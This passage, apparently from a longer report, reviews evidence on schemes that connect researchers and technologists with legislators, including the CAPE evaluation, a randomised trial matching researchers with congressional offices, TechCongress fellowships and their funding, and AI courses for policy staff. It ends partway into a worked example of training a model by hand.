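The Society's count of participants by December 2015 included 334 scientists, 139 MPs, 3 peers and 91 civil servants, according to Thorne. There were fewer policymakers (233) than scientists, presumably because people like Murray took part several times. According to a note published with Iddon's article in 2009, earlier pairs had worked together on local environmental issues and written joint articles, and some scientists had gone on secondment to POST or government departments. The note included no numbers. The Royal Society's *Past Pairing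 Scheme cohorts* links to participants' accounts from 2023 onwards, but has no count of pairs still in touch.

This gap is strange because lasting contact is the point of the scheme. The University of Aberdeen's *From lab bench to backbench* reported Paul Nurse, the Society's president, as saying that it had set up the scheme so that the two sides could "build long-term relationships". A short email to each former pair would help show whether they do. Aylett recognised that her own chance of a longer relationship with Murray depended on his re-election the following May.

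### The CAPE programme evaluation

A larger programme that included short visits provides better evidence. Five English universities (University College London, Cambridge, Manchester, Northumbria and Nottingham) ran Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) from 2020 to 2024 with POST, the Government Office for Science and the innovation agency Nesta. They had a £3.9 million award, according to CAPE's *The Art of the Possible* (2025).

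Through CAPE, policy professionals visited universities, in person or online, to discuss their questions with academics while keeping their usual jobs. University staff went on secondment to government bodies. CAPE also trained officials from one government department, organised workshops and a pairing scheme of its own, and gave seed grants, small sums to get a project started.

Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver (2025), in *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England*, studied the programme while it was running. This is unusual, as Oliver and colleagues had found that most initiatives in the field are poorly evaluated. They interviewed 129 people, spent about 60 hours observing 32 events, and surveyed participants, though only 42 (27%) responded. Respondents reported what their involvement had led to and could choose several outcomes.

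| Outcome | Respondents reporting it |
|---|---|
| Changes to skills and capabilities | 29 (71%) |
| Changes in relationships or trust | 27 (66%) |
| A new understanding of an issue | 26 (63%) |
| Persuading others of a view or course of action | 23 (56%) |
| A shift in views about working together | 19 (46%) |
| Influence on the content or direction of a decision or policy | 17 (41%) |
| Meeting an employer's requirement | 6 (15%) |

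(The percentages fit 41 answers better than 42, so one person may have skipped the question.)

The 41% for influence on decisions is hard to reconcile with the interviews. When Mäkelä and colleagues asked about influence on policy, people described what they hoped would happen and gave no specific examples. The policy professionals among them tended to think of influence in terms of their everyday tasks. A respondent could perhaps have ticked the box because a conversation helped with a project at work, which is useful but far short of changing a law. Mäkelä and colleagues found no evidence that CAPE had affected policy processes or outcomes.

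The other figures have problems too. They are self-reported, mostly by people who had benefited from CAPE's funding, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. No respondent had attended the training workshops for officials, so the table doesn't cover those workshops. 86% of respondents had already done work that connected researchers and officials. They may have learned less than beginners would have, or made better use of the opportunity.

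The lack of evidence that the programme affected policy is only weak evidence that it failed, because most interviewees were still taking part or had only recently finished. Several said any effect on policy would take time to appear. Even a longer study would have had trouble attributing a later decision to a visit or a grant, because the programme was not designed to show which type of activity produces which result.

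CAPE also tended to help people who were already good at working with officials. The seed grant panel looked favourably on applicants with links to other parts of the programme. One organiser admitted that when they had to act quickly, they went to people they had already seen perform well in front of officials. Choosing people this way makes a successful meeting more likely but doesn't bring in anyone new.

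### Joint projects and short visits

CAPE had two kinds of seed grant. For one, an academic and a policy partner applied together. For the other, policy professionals described a problem and academics proposed projects in response. Mäkelä and colleagues found that participants liked the jointly designed projects more consistently than anything else CAPE offered.

Designing a project together gives the policy partner a say in the research question. One academic said a policy body had previously been "a knowledge-taker" that asked what the researchers knew about a topic and sometimes just turned the answer into a briefing. In a joint project, the two sides have to agree on what they are trying to find out, so each learns what the other considers a useful answer. They also work together long enough to pick up tacit knowledge about how the other side operates.

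Academics also thought that funding could determine whether a policy partner took an interest. One said that the budget kept the project focused, and that the work was "good enough to get started", though not rigorous enough for a top journal. A researcher who insisted on journal standards might well have finished after the policy partner no longer needed the result.

The university visits got more mixed reviews. A coordinator took the visitor's questions and arranged conversations with a range of academics. One visitor found these "very mind-expanding" and had not expected to discuss the philosopher Michel Foucault. Another said the visit was "almost like speed-dating academics", which produced plenty of ideas but didn't help much with thinking deeply about the problem.

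Both reactions make sense, because a string of short meetings is good for finding angles on a problem that nobody in the department has considered, but not for working through any one of them. The visitor has to explain the problem again to each new academic, and none of the academics has to stay to see whether the idea would work. One of CAPE's organisers thought that meetings with academics from less obvious fields worked well if the visitors knew clearly what they wanted.

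Joint projects may be less popular than the interviews suggest. Some partners had worked together before, so part of their satisfaction may come from that earlier relationship. People who receive a grant also have a reason to like it. Mäkelä and colleagues interviewed only 13 people about the jointly designed projects and 10 about the visits to universities.

Joint projects also have drawbacks. They take too long to set up for an urgent decision, and universities are slow to process them. Government partners may also decide never to publish the results. One official explained that the answers to research questions can make life difficult for someone balancing political, economic and social demands, and that the relationship has to be strong enough to discuss this. An unpublished study hurts an academic whose career depends on publications, even if the official found it valuable.

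Smith's preferred remedy was longer engagement, which Britain has also tried. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, pays for 18-month policy fellowships. A fellow spends three months planning the work with the host, a year on secondment and three months sharing what both sides learned. Morris and Tofts (2025), in *Stepping Up*, found that relationships were the greatest strength of the fellowships that began in 2023, but were hard to sustain because civil servants changed jobs so often.

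Fellows and hosts consistently said that even 18 months was too short. Slow onboarding and the 2024 general election used up part of the time. Many researchers had expected to write journal articles, while hosts often wanted analysis straight away and hadn't allowed time for newcomers to settle in. Morris and Tofts recommended two years, along with a network of former fellows, hosts and universities so that the connection doesn't depend on one official staying in the same job.

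## A randomised trial of matching researchers with congressional offices

Mäkelä and colleagues surveyed only people who had taken part in CAPE, so they couldn't tell what those people would have done without it. A randomised trial can, because chance decides who takes part, so participants and non-participants should otherwise be alike. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 trial in the US Congress of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration (RPC), a programme based at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) that matches researchers with congressional offices. The trial concerned child and family policy, not AI.

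The team randomised both congressional offices and researchers. Penn State's *Evaluation of the Research to Policy Collaboration Model (RPC)*, the trial's public registration, reports that 48 offices received the programme and 48 served as controls. Of the 226 researchers, 151 received the programme and 75 did not. The team planned to recruit from both parties and to include members who rarely sponsored bills on children as well as those who often did.

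### From the first interview to the follow-up

RPC employees began by interviewing each office's staff about the legislator's goals for the session. They also recruited researchers through email lists, academic contacts and cold calls, and catalogued what each one knew. The researchers then took online training, which included role-playing, in how Congress works, how to build relationships with staff, and how to follow lobbying rules.

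The RPC interviewed the office again about its near-term needs. It then chose a small team of researchers based on their expertise and availability, and sometimes because they had worked in the legislator's state. The researchers and congressional staff met in Washington on "Hill Days". An RPC employee attended to introduce everyone, remind the staff of what they had asked for and keep the conversation on topic.

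After the meeting, the RPC wrote up the goals, set a timeline and named someone to follow up. The office could then ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness for a hearing or comments on a bill's wording.

Control offices received publicly available research materials, such as a policy brief by email, and control researchers received a standard set of training materials. The trial therefore measured arranged contact against documents, which is a harder test than comparing it with nothing.

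### What changed in the offices

In the six months after the programme began, the offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them contained research language. Crowley and colleagues found that 23.3% more programme offices than control offices introduced a bill with research language, and 20.8% fewer introduced one without it. The programme did not lead offices to introduce more bills on children and families.

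The team compared how many offices had introduced at least one such bill, so an office with five counted the same as an office with one. Penn State described this result in a press release as over 20% more bills, which is a different claim.

The paper gives no margin of error for the 23.3%, and it's unclear whether the figure is a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. About 65% of all the offices introduced a bill with research language. (The published percentages fit 92 offices, so four may have been left out of the count.) If the two groups were the same size, a difference of 23.3 percentage points would mean that about 77% of programme offices and 54% of control offices introduced such a bill, a gap of roughly 11 offices. A relative increase of 23.3% would mean about 72% and 58%, a gap of only about 6 offices.

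Max Crowley and Taylor Scott, who direct the programme, later called the difference statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A simple calculation supports this only if the figure is in percentage points, and even then the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 42 points.

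The team also asked staff to rate the value of research on a five-point scale. Programme offices valued it 7% more than control offices did for understanding problems (conceptual use). If control offices averaged 4 out of 5, the gain would be about 0.3 points. If the programme had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.04). This evidence is suggestive but not firm, especially as the team tested three uses of research and found a difference in only one.

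The survey showed no clear difference in how much offices valued research for deciding what a policy should contain (instrumental use) or for defending a position they already held (tactical use). In a press release, Penn State took the second result to mean that members had not become more likely to cherry-pick statistics. But the survey measured what staff valued, not what they did, and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest change.

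The registration also included a plan to count uses of research in both official statements and bills. The paper reports only whether an office introduced a bill of each type, and has no result for statements.

### What changed for the researchers

Researchers in the programme came to rate their knowledge of the lobbying rules more highly and to believe more strongly that policy work improved their research. Both ratings fell in the control group. Contact with policymakers also fell in the control group but stayed roughly steady among researchers in the programme, so the programme seems to have prevented a decline in contact rather than increased it.

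Crowley and colleagues suggest that the political climate discouraged the controls, since many researchers at the time worried about how the federal government was using science. That may be right, but the trial's design also explains part of the difference in contact, because any researcher the RPC took to a Hill Day met policymakers there, whether or not the experience made them want to do it again.

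### What research terms in a bill can show

Coders marked a bill as using research if, for example, it referred to scientific evidence, cited peer-reviewed work, discussed a statistical result or called for a study. Because assignment to the programme was random, a real difference between the groups would mean the programme changed the wording of some bills. The programme also offered comments on bills and language for them, so the team was measuring something close to what it had provided.

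A bill's wording can change without its policy changing. An aide can decide what a bill will do and then add the phrase "evidence-based", and a legislator who wants to delay a decision can call for a study. The coders would count both, since they looked for references to research without checking whether the bill represented it accurately. This limitation matters because Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking*, found that Congress mostly uses science to support established positions.

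Counting terms also misses influence that leaves no trace in the text, as when a researcher might persuade an aide to drop a bad clause or a whole bill. Correcting "substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act would also add no research terms, so a trial using this measure would record no effect.

Bills that contain research language seem to pass more often. *Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states* (Buttikofer, 2026) reports on a Penn State analysis of 27,703 state bills about child abuse and neglect, which found that bills that became law were about 25 to 27% more likely to include such language. This doesn't show that adding the language helps, because legislators with skilled staff may be better at both citing research and passing bills.

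### Who built the relationships

Two of the trial paper's co-authors, Guillot-Wright and Oliver, also studied the programme, which neither had helped to run. For *Improving the influence of evidence in policy creation* (2022), they interviewed 17 policymakers, 23 researchers and 5 RPC employees. Guillot-Wright moved to the Washington area and observed 24 Hill Day meetings.

The trial produced no evidence that researchers and policymakers had formed long-term relationships. The RPC's employees scheduled the meetings, answered the emails and passed on the research, so congressional staff got to know those employees instead of the researchers. One researcher felt close to the RPC team but wasn't confident about sending anything to an office directly. Another wondered whether the work "just sort of disappears into the ether of the Hill".

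Having an RPC employee at meetings made researchers less nervous, but it also left them with less of the relationship-building to do. The arrangement may suit a busy office, which can deal with one contact more easily than with dozens of academics. Guillot-Wright and Oliver leave open whether long relationships improve the use of evidence more than single conversations do.

The matching programme has lasted longer than the matches it made. The Society for Research in Child Development is turning its own service for members into a certified version of the programme, according to SRCD's *Child Policy Connect*. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Texas team adapted the model for its state legislature.

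In the interviews, Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no overall change in the staff's attitudes to evidence, whereas the survey showed a gain of 7%. That gain might be too small to notice in 17 people, or staff may have answered the survey more favourably after several helpful meetings.

Participants were mostly positive, but both researchers and congressional staff complained that there were too many people in the room. Some staff confused the RPC with the Congressional Research Service. One researcher found that people mostly didn't want to discuss the prepared material. The training also shrank from live sessions to recorded videos, which most researchers did not watch. Researchers got more out of an in-person session just before the meetings.

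### Emailing state legislators in the pandemic

*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial in which some of the same team tested a cheaper approach, emailing research summaries to state legislators on health committees and to their staff. The programme, known as SCOPE, ran from spring 2020 to March 2021. The team randomly assigned 3,034 legislators to receive the emails and 1,016 to receive none. They kept the control group small because withholding information during the COVID-19 pandemic seemed unethical.

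Legislators could receive up to 75 emails, roughly one or two a week. Each email linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet, usually on a topic that legislative staff had raised with the RPC. The researcher who wrote the fact sheet appeared as the sender and answered any replies. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify.

The team then used software to search the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for around 200 research phrases. Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more posts containing these phrases (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). This interval is much more informative than anything Crowley and colleagues published about the bills, because the sample was far larger.

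The effect was small in absolute terms. Over 16 months, legislators averaged 1.59 posts with the emails and 1.36 without, and about 70% wrote no such posts. The emails increased posts that used the language of data and analysis, but reduced posts about producing or sharing new research. The paper's abstract gives this reduction as 31%, but the results table gives a ratio of 0.31, which is a reduction of 69%.

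Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misrepresented a study would still count as using research. Posts are also further from lawmaking than bills. Because the controls received no emails, the trial can't show whether the choice of topics and the named sender worked better than an ordinary newsletter would have.

### How far the results carry over to AI

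Child and family policy may be unusually well suited to this kind of programme. Taylor Scott said in the press release that the subject offers many chances for non-partisan conversation, unlike many other important topics.

One difficulty is that AI research moves quickly. SCOPE's fact sheets should stay accurate for years because they drew on bodies of research instead of single studies, but an AI version of SCOPE would have to keep correcting fact sheets it had already sent. It would help to have an intermediary that stays in touch with offices even if the researchers don't.

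Independent experts would also be harder to find in AI. The RPC recruited from a field where few researchers would profit from a particular bill, whereas many AI researchers work for the companies that AI bills would regulate. Training in the lobbying rules would not remove this conflict of interest, because an employee can avoid asking for a vote and still explain everything from the employer's point of view. Sending several researchers with different employers and opinions would help, but congressional staff already found the meetings crowded.

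Commercial interests could weaken or strengthen the effect. Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, write that profitable industries drive many policy decisions. AI companies can give an office their own experts and even a draft bill, as Anthropic did, so an outside researcher may add less or have less influence. But an office that hears mainly from companies may value an independent researcher more. California legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, thought stronger links with universities would make them less reliant on lobbyists.

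No comparable trial with AI researchers appears to have been published. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers a different kind of trial, which gives some people access to AI and measures how it affects them.

Such a trial need not be expensive. Scott and colleagues put the cost of the RPC at about $1,600 per office, so 48 offices would cost about $77,000, plus the cost of measuring the results. AI researchers' time might well cost more. The larger problem is that many offices would introduce no AI bill in six months. The organisers could instead give aides in both groups the same flawed draft bill and see who finds the mistakes.

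## Technologists working inside congressional offices

Embedded advisers can get to know congressional staff directly, without the go-betweens that the Research-to-Policy Collaboration relied on. The non-profit TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, according to its programme manager Aleena Khan in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*.

Not all technologists in congressional offices have built or tested AI systems. Khan writes that TechCongress first looked for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering, and later also took journalists, geneticists and economists. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, nine of whom have AI in their portfolios. The others work on subjects such as privacy, energy and export controls.

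### A year on Capitol Hill

Fellows arrive in Washington in January. TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* advertised 2026 stipends at a yearly rate of $73,500 for early-career fellows and $96,720 for mid-career fellows.

The fellowship begins with a three-week orientation. In 2026 the fellows spent the first week learning how Congress works, including which committees handle which issues, and mapping the outside groups that deal with Congress. In the second week, according to TechCongress, they practised planning a hearing and learned how offices use letters and memos. Former fellows took them through past work on data privacy and on making companies answer for their algorithms. The orientation ended with a reception where the fellows met staff from offices that might host them.

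Fellows then have to find an office. TechCongress circulates their details in Congress and makes introductions, but each office interviews and chooses its own fellows, and a fellow can turn down an offer. Sixteen fellows arrived in January 2026, though the list of placements contains 15. TechCongress had hoped to place 20, according to its *Meet the Fellows*.

TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* allows six weeks for orientation and placement combined. The early-career term runs from January to October, with an optional two-week extension. Without the extension, fellows spend about eight and a half months in the office. They read bills and the news, meet visitors and advise colleagues, and some help organise hearings. Halfway through the year, TechCongress gathers the fellows to discuss finding a job, and towards the end it offers sessions with a career coach.

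TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a law passed. It judges success more by what fellows learn and whether they know what they want to do next. These are reasonable measures for a training programme, but they don't cover whether the office learned anything.

### The 2018 programme evaluation

TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, wanted to know what fellows contributed to their offices and how they could contribute more. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), the evaluator David Shorr interviewed ten fellows from the first three classes and seven senior staff who had supervised them, four Democrats and three Republicans. He usually spoke to the fellow first so he could ask the supervisor about the same events.

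Shorr asked all ten fellows which tools they had used to influence policy.

| Tool | Fellows who named it |
|---|---|
| Letters from a member of Congress | 7 |
| Staffing hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Commissioning studies | 1 |
| Finding information quickly | 1 |

Letters to agencies and companies are fairly easy to learn to write and can get results without a vote. Fellows disagreed about how much letters achieve. One said they "shame the recipients into doing what you want them to do", while another thought an office that really cared about an issue should legislate.

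Shorr took the low number for bills as a sign that bills are much harder and slower. His timing probably also lowered the number, because five of the ten fellows were only in their third month. The fellow who worked on amendments had picked bills that already had a good chance of passing.

Some useful work leaves no document, so counting research terms in bills would miss it. One fellow, for example, called other offices that were pushing technology proposals the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes persuaded them to drop or change the proposals.

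Meetings with outside visitors suited the fellows especially well. Some committee offices receive an almost constant stream of lobbyists and other visitors, many of whom make claims about what a technology can do. A technologist can ask how the product works and judge the answer immediately. Shorr calls the fellows "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". He contrasts these private meetings with hearings, which are public and sometimes theatrical. The meetings also require little knowledge of procedure, so a newcomer can be useful quickly. One supervisor thought a fellow was ready to take meetings alone after a couple of months.

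Offices probably need this skill even more now. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A year's stipends for all 15 TechCongress fellows would total less than $1.5 million, even at the higher rate.

One fellow arrived not knowing what policymaking involved and at first thought government typically had grand ideas but couldn't carry them out. Colleagues who talked all day seemed to be "signaling like they're doing work". The fellow was used to jobs in which people build or discover things, and took a while to see that the staff of an office have a different task. They have to advise a powerful person about a complicated system, and everyone they consult has a different view of it. They talk to collect those views and work out together what to recommend. The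 fellow came to see this as "shared thinking" and, by the time of the interview, was also having conversations all day.

Shorr's sample of ten fellows is small, and he wrote that the project "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness". He took the programme's success to be clear from its reputation, its placements and the satisfaction of those involved. Suggestions for changing how TechCongress operates went into a separate confidential report. He did mention that some fellows ended up in dysfunctional offices, where colleagues competed to do something the boss could take credit for. His findings are good evidence of how fellows spend their time, but they can't show whether offices with a fellow make better decisions.

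### What each side taught the other

Fellows learned mostly by watching. One attributed 95% of the learning to just showing up, and admitted they had probably made more work at first for colleagues, who had to fix what the fellow had done. A supervisor who had once been a fellow said people pick up skills this way such as following the half-sentences that staff speak in, holding a meeting while walking down a corridor, and finding the one useful fact in an academic article.

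They also learned that, in general, Democrats questioned companies harder and Republicans questioned agencies harder. One fellow warned that anyone who went further than their own party usually did should expect pushback.

Many fellows found politics the hardest part of the work. One supervisor said that fellows often lack the ability to "apply a political filter", meaning to ask whether a policy would get any attention, whether people back home would read about it in the local paper, and whether the office could make them understand it. A fellow who ignores these questions will waste time on proposals that no member will adopt. But the filter can also exclude work that matters. An office still needs somebody who will insist on correcting the phrase "substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act, even though no local paper would report the correction.

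Supervisors disagreed about how political a fellow's work should be. One office had a firm rule against giving fellows politically charged subjects. A senior staffer elsewhere thought fellows had better political instincts than people assumed, and saw no reason to keep them away from such subjects.

What the offices learned is less clear. One fellow noticed within a month of starting that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Another prepared a member to question Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, when he testified in 2018. This fellow was proud of the office's performance and blamed the generally weak questioning on Congress's lack of technical staff. That is probably part of the explanation, but members also had only a few minutes each.

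Supervisors said their fellow had made the office faster or added another layer of expertise to its policies. These compliments are about extra capacity and don't show that anyone in the office came to understand technology differently. Shorr's list of questions included whether working with a fellow had changed how supervisors saw the subject or whose advice they trusted, but his published findings don't include their answers. Six of the seven supervisors said in some form that technology affects every area of policy, but they may well have believed that before the fellow arrived.

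One of the fellows with the most policy experience doubted that technical knowledge was what mattered. "I'm an activist more than a technologist", this fellow said, and credited success in Congress to an activist's ability to break a problem into pieces that an office can handle. In this fellow's view, engineers know far more than an office can use. Shorr partly agreed, and recommended that each class include one or two people with a policy background to guide the others, though he noted that there are too few such people to fill a whole programme. The fellow had both activist and engineering skills, so it is hard to know how the year would have gone without the engineering. The meetings with lobbyists suggest that technical knowledge has some value.

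Another fellow was wary of being overconfident in fields he didn't know. He had been at odds with two other TechCongress fellows, one current and one former, over an issue within his own expertise, and this made him more careful in other people's fields. His caution is justified, because an office with a single technologist tends to bring that person every technical question, and the staff often can't tell where that person's expertise ends. One fellow's portfolio in 2026 includes the Space Force, cybersecurity, financial services and education.

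An office may also have a technologist who works on something else. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is hosting a fellow in 2026, but TechCongress lists his subject as consumer protection with a focus on privacy. Quite possibly, nobody asked him to read the definition of a frontier model.

### From fellow to permanent staff

TechCongress hopes that useful fellows will persuade offices to create permanent jobs for technologists. By the time of Shorr's interviews, this had happened twice. Chris Soghoian had stayed on with Senator Ron Wyden, and Sunmin Kim with Senator Brian Schatz. Wyden hosted fellows again in 2021, and both senators did in 2026.

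Five members of the 2025 class became congressional staff. This brought the total to 35 of about 130 fellows, or 27%, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*. At least three of the five now work where they served as fellows. Rahul Hebbar stayed with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Ilona Bodnar with the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and Joshua Chavez with Representative John McGuire. The 2025 edition of TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists Bodnar's fellowship placement, and its *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Chavez's.

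A permanent post is good evidence of a lasting collaboration, but the office may have given the technologist an ordinary job rather than created a technical one. Bodnar's title is technical policy adviser, while Dhruv Kathuria, another of the five, is a legislative assistant who covers labour and trade as well as emerging technologies. TechCongress doesn't say which of the jobs are new. Its total also seems to include everyone who ever moved into a staff job, so fewer may still work in Congress.

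One of TechCongress's rules may encourage offices to hire technologists. TechCongress's *How to host a fellow* explains that an office usually can't have fellows two years in a row, because under ethics rules fellows shouldn't replace regular employees. An office that has come to depend on its technologist must therefore hire one, do without for a year, or borrow one from a different programme.

TechCongress estimates that about a third of former fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. Those who return to companies take back a much better understanding of Congress, which might help their employers comply with the law or lobby. One former fellow told Shorr they wanted to return to public service despite a significant pay cut.

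### Shorter, longer and more specialised fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has long sent scientists to work in government, began placing AI fellows in Congress in 2023 through a rapid-response version of its programme. Placements last 10 to 12 months, much like TechCongress's, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2018, one of the supervisors Shorr interviewed had found ordinary AAAS fellows less able than TechCongress's to work outside their research specialty, and less familiar with the basics of government. This was one person's opinion, and it predates the AAAS AI cohort. An office drafting a bill on a fellow's specialty may need a narrow specialist.

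Stanford University sends technically trained students to Washington for ten weeks in the summer, some of them to congressional offices. One student changed the text of a bill in that time. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024) describes how Allison Jia, a computer science student, joined the Senate Homeland Security Committee as its staff were finishing the PREPARED for AI Act, which covers how federal agencies buy and use AI. The team took comments from more than 100 outside parties. When Jia objected to a definition, she researched it and explained her reasons, and by her account the team made the changes she thought were needed.

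This is the most direct kind of instrumental use, and it's the sort of help that the drafters of the FRONTIER Act needed. Jia was lucky to arrive after the bill existed but while its wording was still open. A student from the previous year had helped organise a hearing that contributed to the bill, so the programme was involved for longer than either student was. Jia also learned from the work, having thought that building technology was the only way to do good, and she left wanting to work on policy eventually.

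The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit focused on emerging technologies such as AI and biotechnology, offers the longest placements of the four, at up to two years. Fellows may go to an agency or a think tank instead of Congress. They don't need policy experience, and they receive ten weeks of part-time remote training before their placements.

Every fellow who has finished Horizon's programme has stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that makes the case for donating to Horizon. This figure may not be comparable with TechCongress's much lower ones, because "policy" could include policy jobs at companies. If it does, nearly all of TechCongress's former fellows might qualify too.

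### Who pays the fellows

Congressional ethics rules forbid offices from contributing to a fellow's stipend, according to TechCongress, so the money has to come from outside. In October 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised a Politico investigation, which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker backed by Silicon Valley billionaires, with ties to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Lazzaro described the influence as covert. That may be too strong, because Open Philanthropy published the names of the 15 people in the first class of its own technology fellowship.

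Horizon has drawn most of the criticism. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start up, and Good Ventures, a charity run by the same couple, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the arrangement was a conflict of interest and that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

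The newspaper's main example concerns export controls on advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which aims to let American customers buy the best chips before foreign ones. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The example is weak evidence of influence, since many national security hawks also support export controls and Banks could have reached his position without help. It also fits badly with Stretton's description of the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress, because export controls can reduce chipmakers' sales.

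Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and lets the host direct the fellow's work. It said its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. The newspaper also noted that some fellows had published essays against overly burdensome AI regulation.

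This reply deals well with the suspicion that funders tell fellows what to say, but it is less convincing about who applies. A programme known for its connection to people who worry about AI will probably attract applicants who worry about it too, even if nobody asks for their opinions. Fellows who hope to stay in the field may also be reluctant to annoy one of its largest funders. But the office chooses the fellow and can ignore the advice. An anonymous survey of fellows before and after their placements would help show how closely their views match their funders'.

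TechCongress tries to avoid the problem by taking money from many funders. It has said in a job advertisement that it accepts no money from technology companies or other corporations, and that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget. Fellows must also sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. TechCongress aims to place equal numbers with each party, and in 2026 eight fellows went to Democrats, six to Republicans and one to a committee with no party listed. Having many funders protects a programme from the demands of any one funder, but the programme can still be influenced by a view that all its funders share.

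Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, broadly approves of privately funded fellowships, especially if the fellows stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress depends on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Congress sets its own budget and once had a technology office. Kosar says voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians are willing to argue for more.

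## Short AI courses for legislators and officials

An office that can't get a technologist can still send its own staff on a course. Every year since 2022, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has brought about two dozen congressional staff to California for a three-day boot camp. Imperial College London runs a nine-month fellowship in which senior civil servants each work on their own AI project with an academic mentor.

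| | Stanford boot camp | Imperial fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 congressional staff in 2026 | 20 senior civil servants in 2025 |
| Time | 3 full days | 6 to 8 hours a month for 9 months |
| Teaching | 15 sessions, 3 evening talks and 2 laboratory visits | 4 days on campus and at least 5 meetings with a mentor |
| What participants leave with | A certificate | A written product, such as a white paper or blog post |
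| Price | Free, with flights, hotel and meals | £1,500 for 2027 |

### Three days at Stanford

Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for the camp of 10–12 August, gives most subjects an hour. The first day covered data, chips, risk and governance. The second covered health care, robots, schools, government's own use of AI and the role of business. On the third day, the staff visited a national laboratory and heard about scientific discovery, energy, national security, law and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Most of the teachers were Stanford academics.

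Of the 24 staff at the camp, eleven worked for Democrats, ten for Republicans and three for committees with no party listed. Some handled energy or health and had little to do with AI law, while others write it. Will Burns, who studied international relations and medieval history, leads on AI for Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the month before the camp began.

Stanford HAI doesn't accept congressional fellows into its boot camp, according to *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026), so TechCongress's technologists can't attend. This seems sensible, since permanent staff are more likely to still be working in Congress when the next bill comes up.

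HAI has also tried a shorter version for state government. Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* describes a one-day camp on AI governance, schools and public services, which 35 California policymakers travelled from Sacramento to attend on 6 December 2024.

### Nine months at Imperial

Imperial's fellows start with a problem from their own department. The organisers match each fellow with a mentor, and the two agree on what the project will produce. Imperial Policy Forum's *Empowering civil service leaders to harness AI's potential* (2025) reports that the 2025 fellows came from sixteen departments and first met in early March.

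One project piloted an AI model for the Food Standards Agency to help organisations identify which regulations apply to a new food product, according to Imperial College London. A Home Office fellow arranged a workshop with Imperial's design engineers on questions such as whether AI could replace human interviewers. Imperial College London's *Imperial AI Policy Fellowship Programme* also describes an energy official who worked with researcher Francesco Leofante on explainable AI, systems whose decisions people can trace and check. They wrote a paper for use inside the department.

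Imperial's design addresses the complaint that courses for officials are too academic, because the coursework consists of applying the material. But a fellow may learn a lot about one use of AI and little about others. Most of the projects also concern how government can use AI, which is less helpful to officials who have to regulate AI.

Imperial also runs a broader course of eight weekly three-hour sessions, open to civil servants of any grade with no background in computing. Participants train a simple AI model in the first week. More than 330 people have completed the course since 2024, according to Imperial College London's *AI Fundamentals*.

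### Training a model with a pencil

A non-programmer can do this by hand in an afternoon. Suppose the model must predict how many minutes an official needs to read a memo, and its only example is a two-page memo that took six minutes. The model's one adjustable number, minutes per page, starts at a guess of 1.

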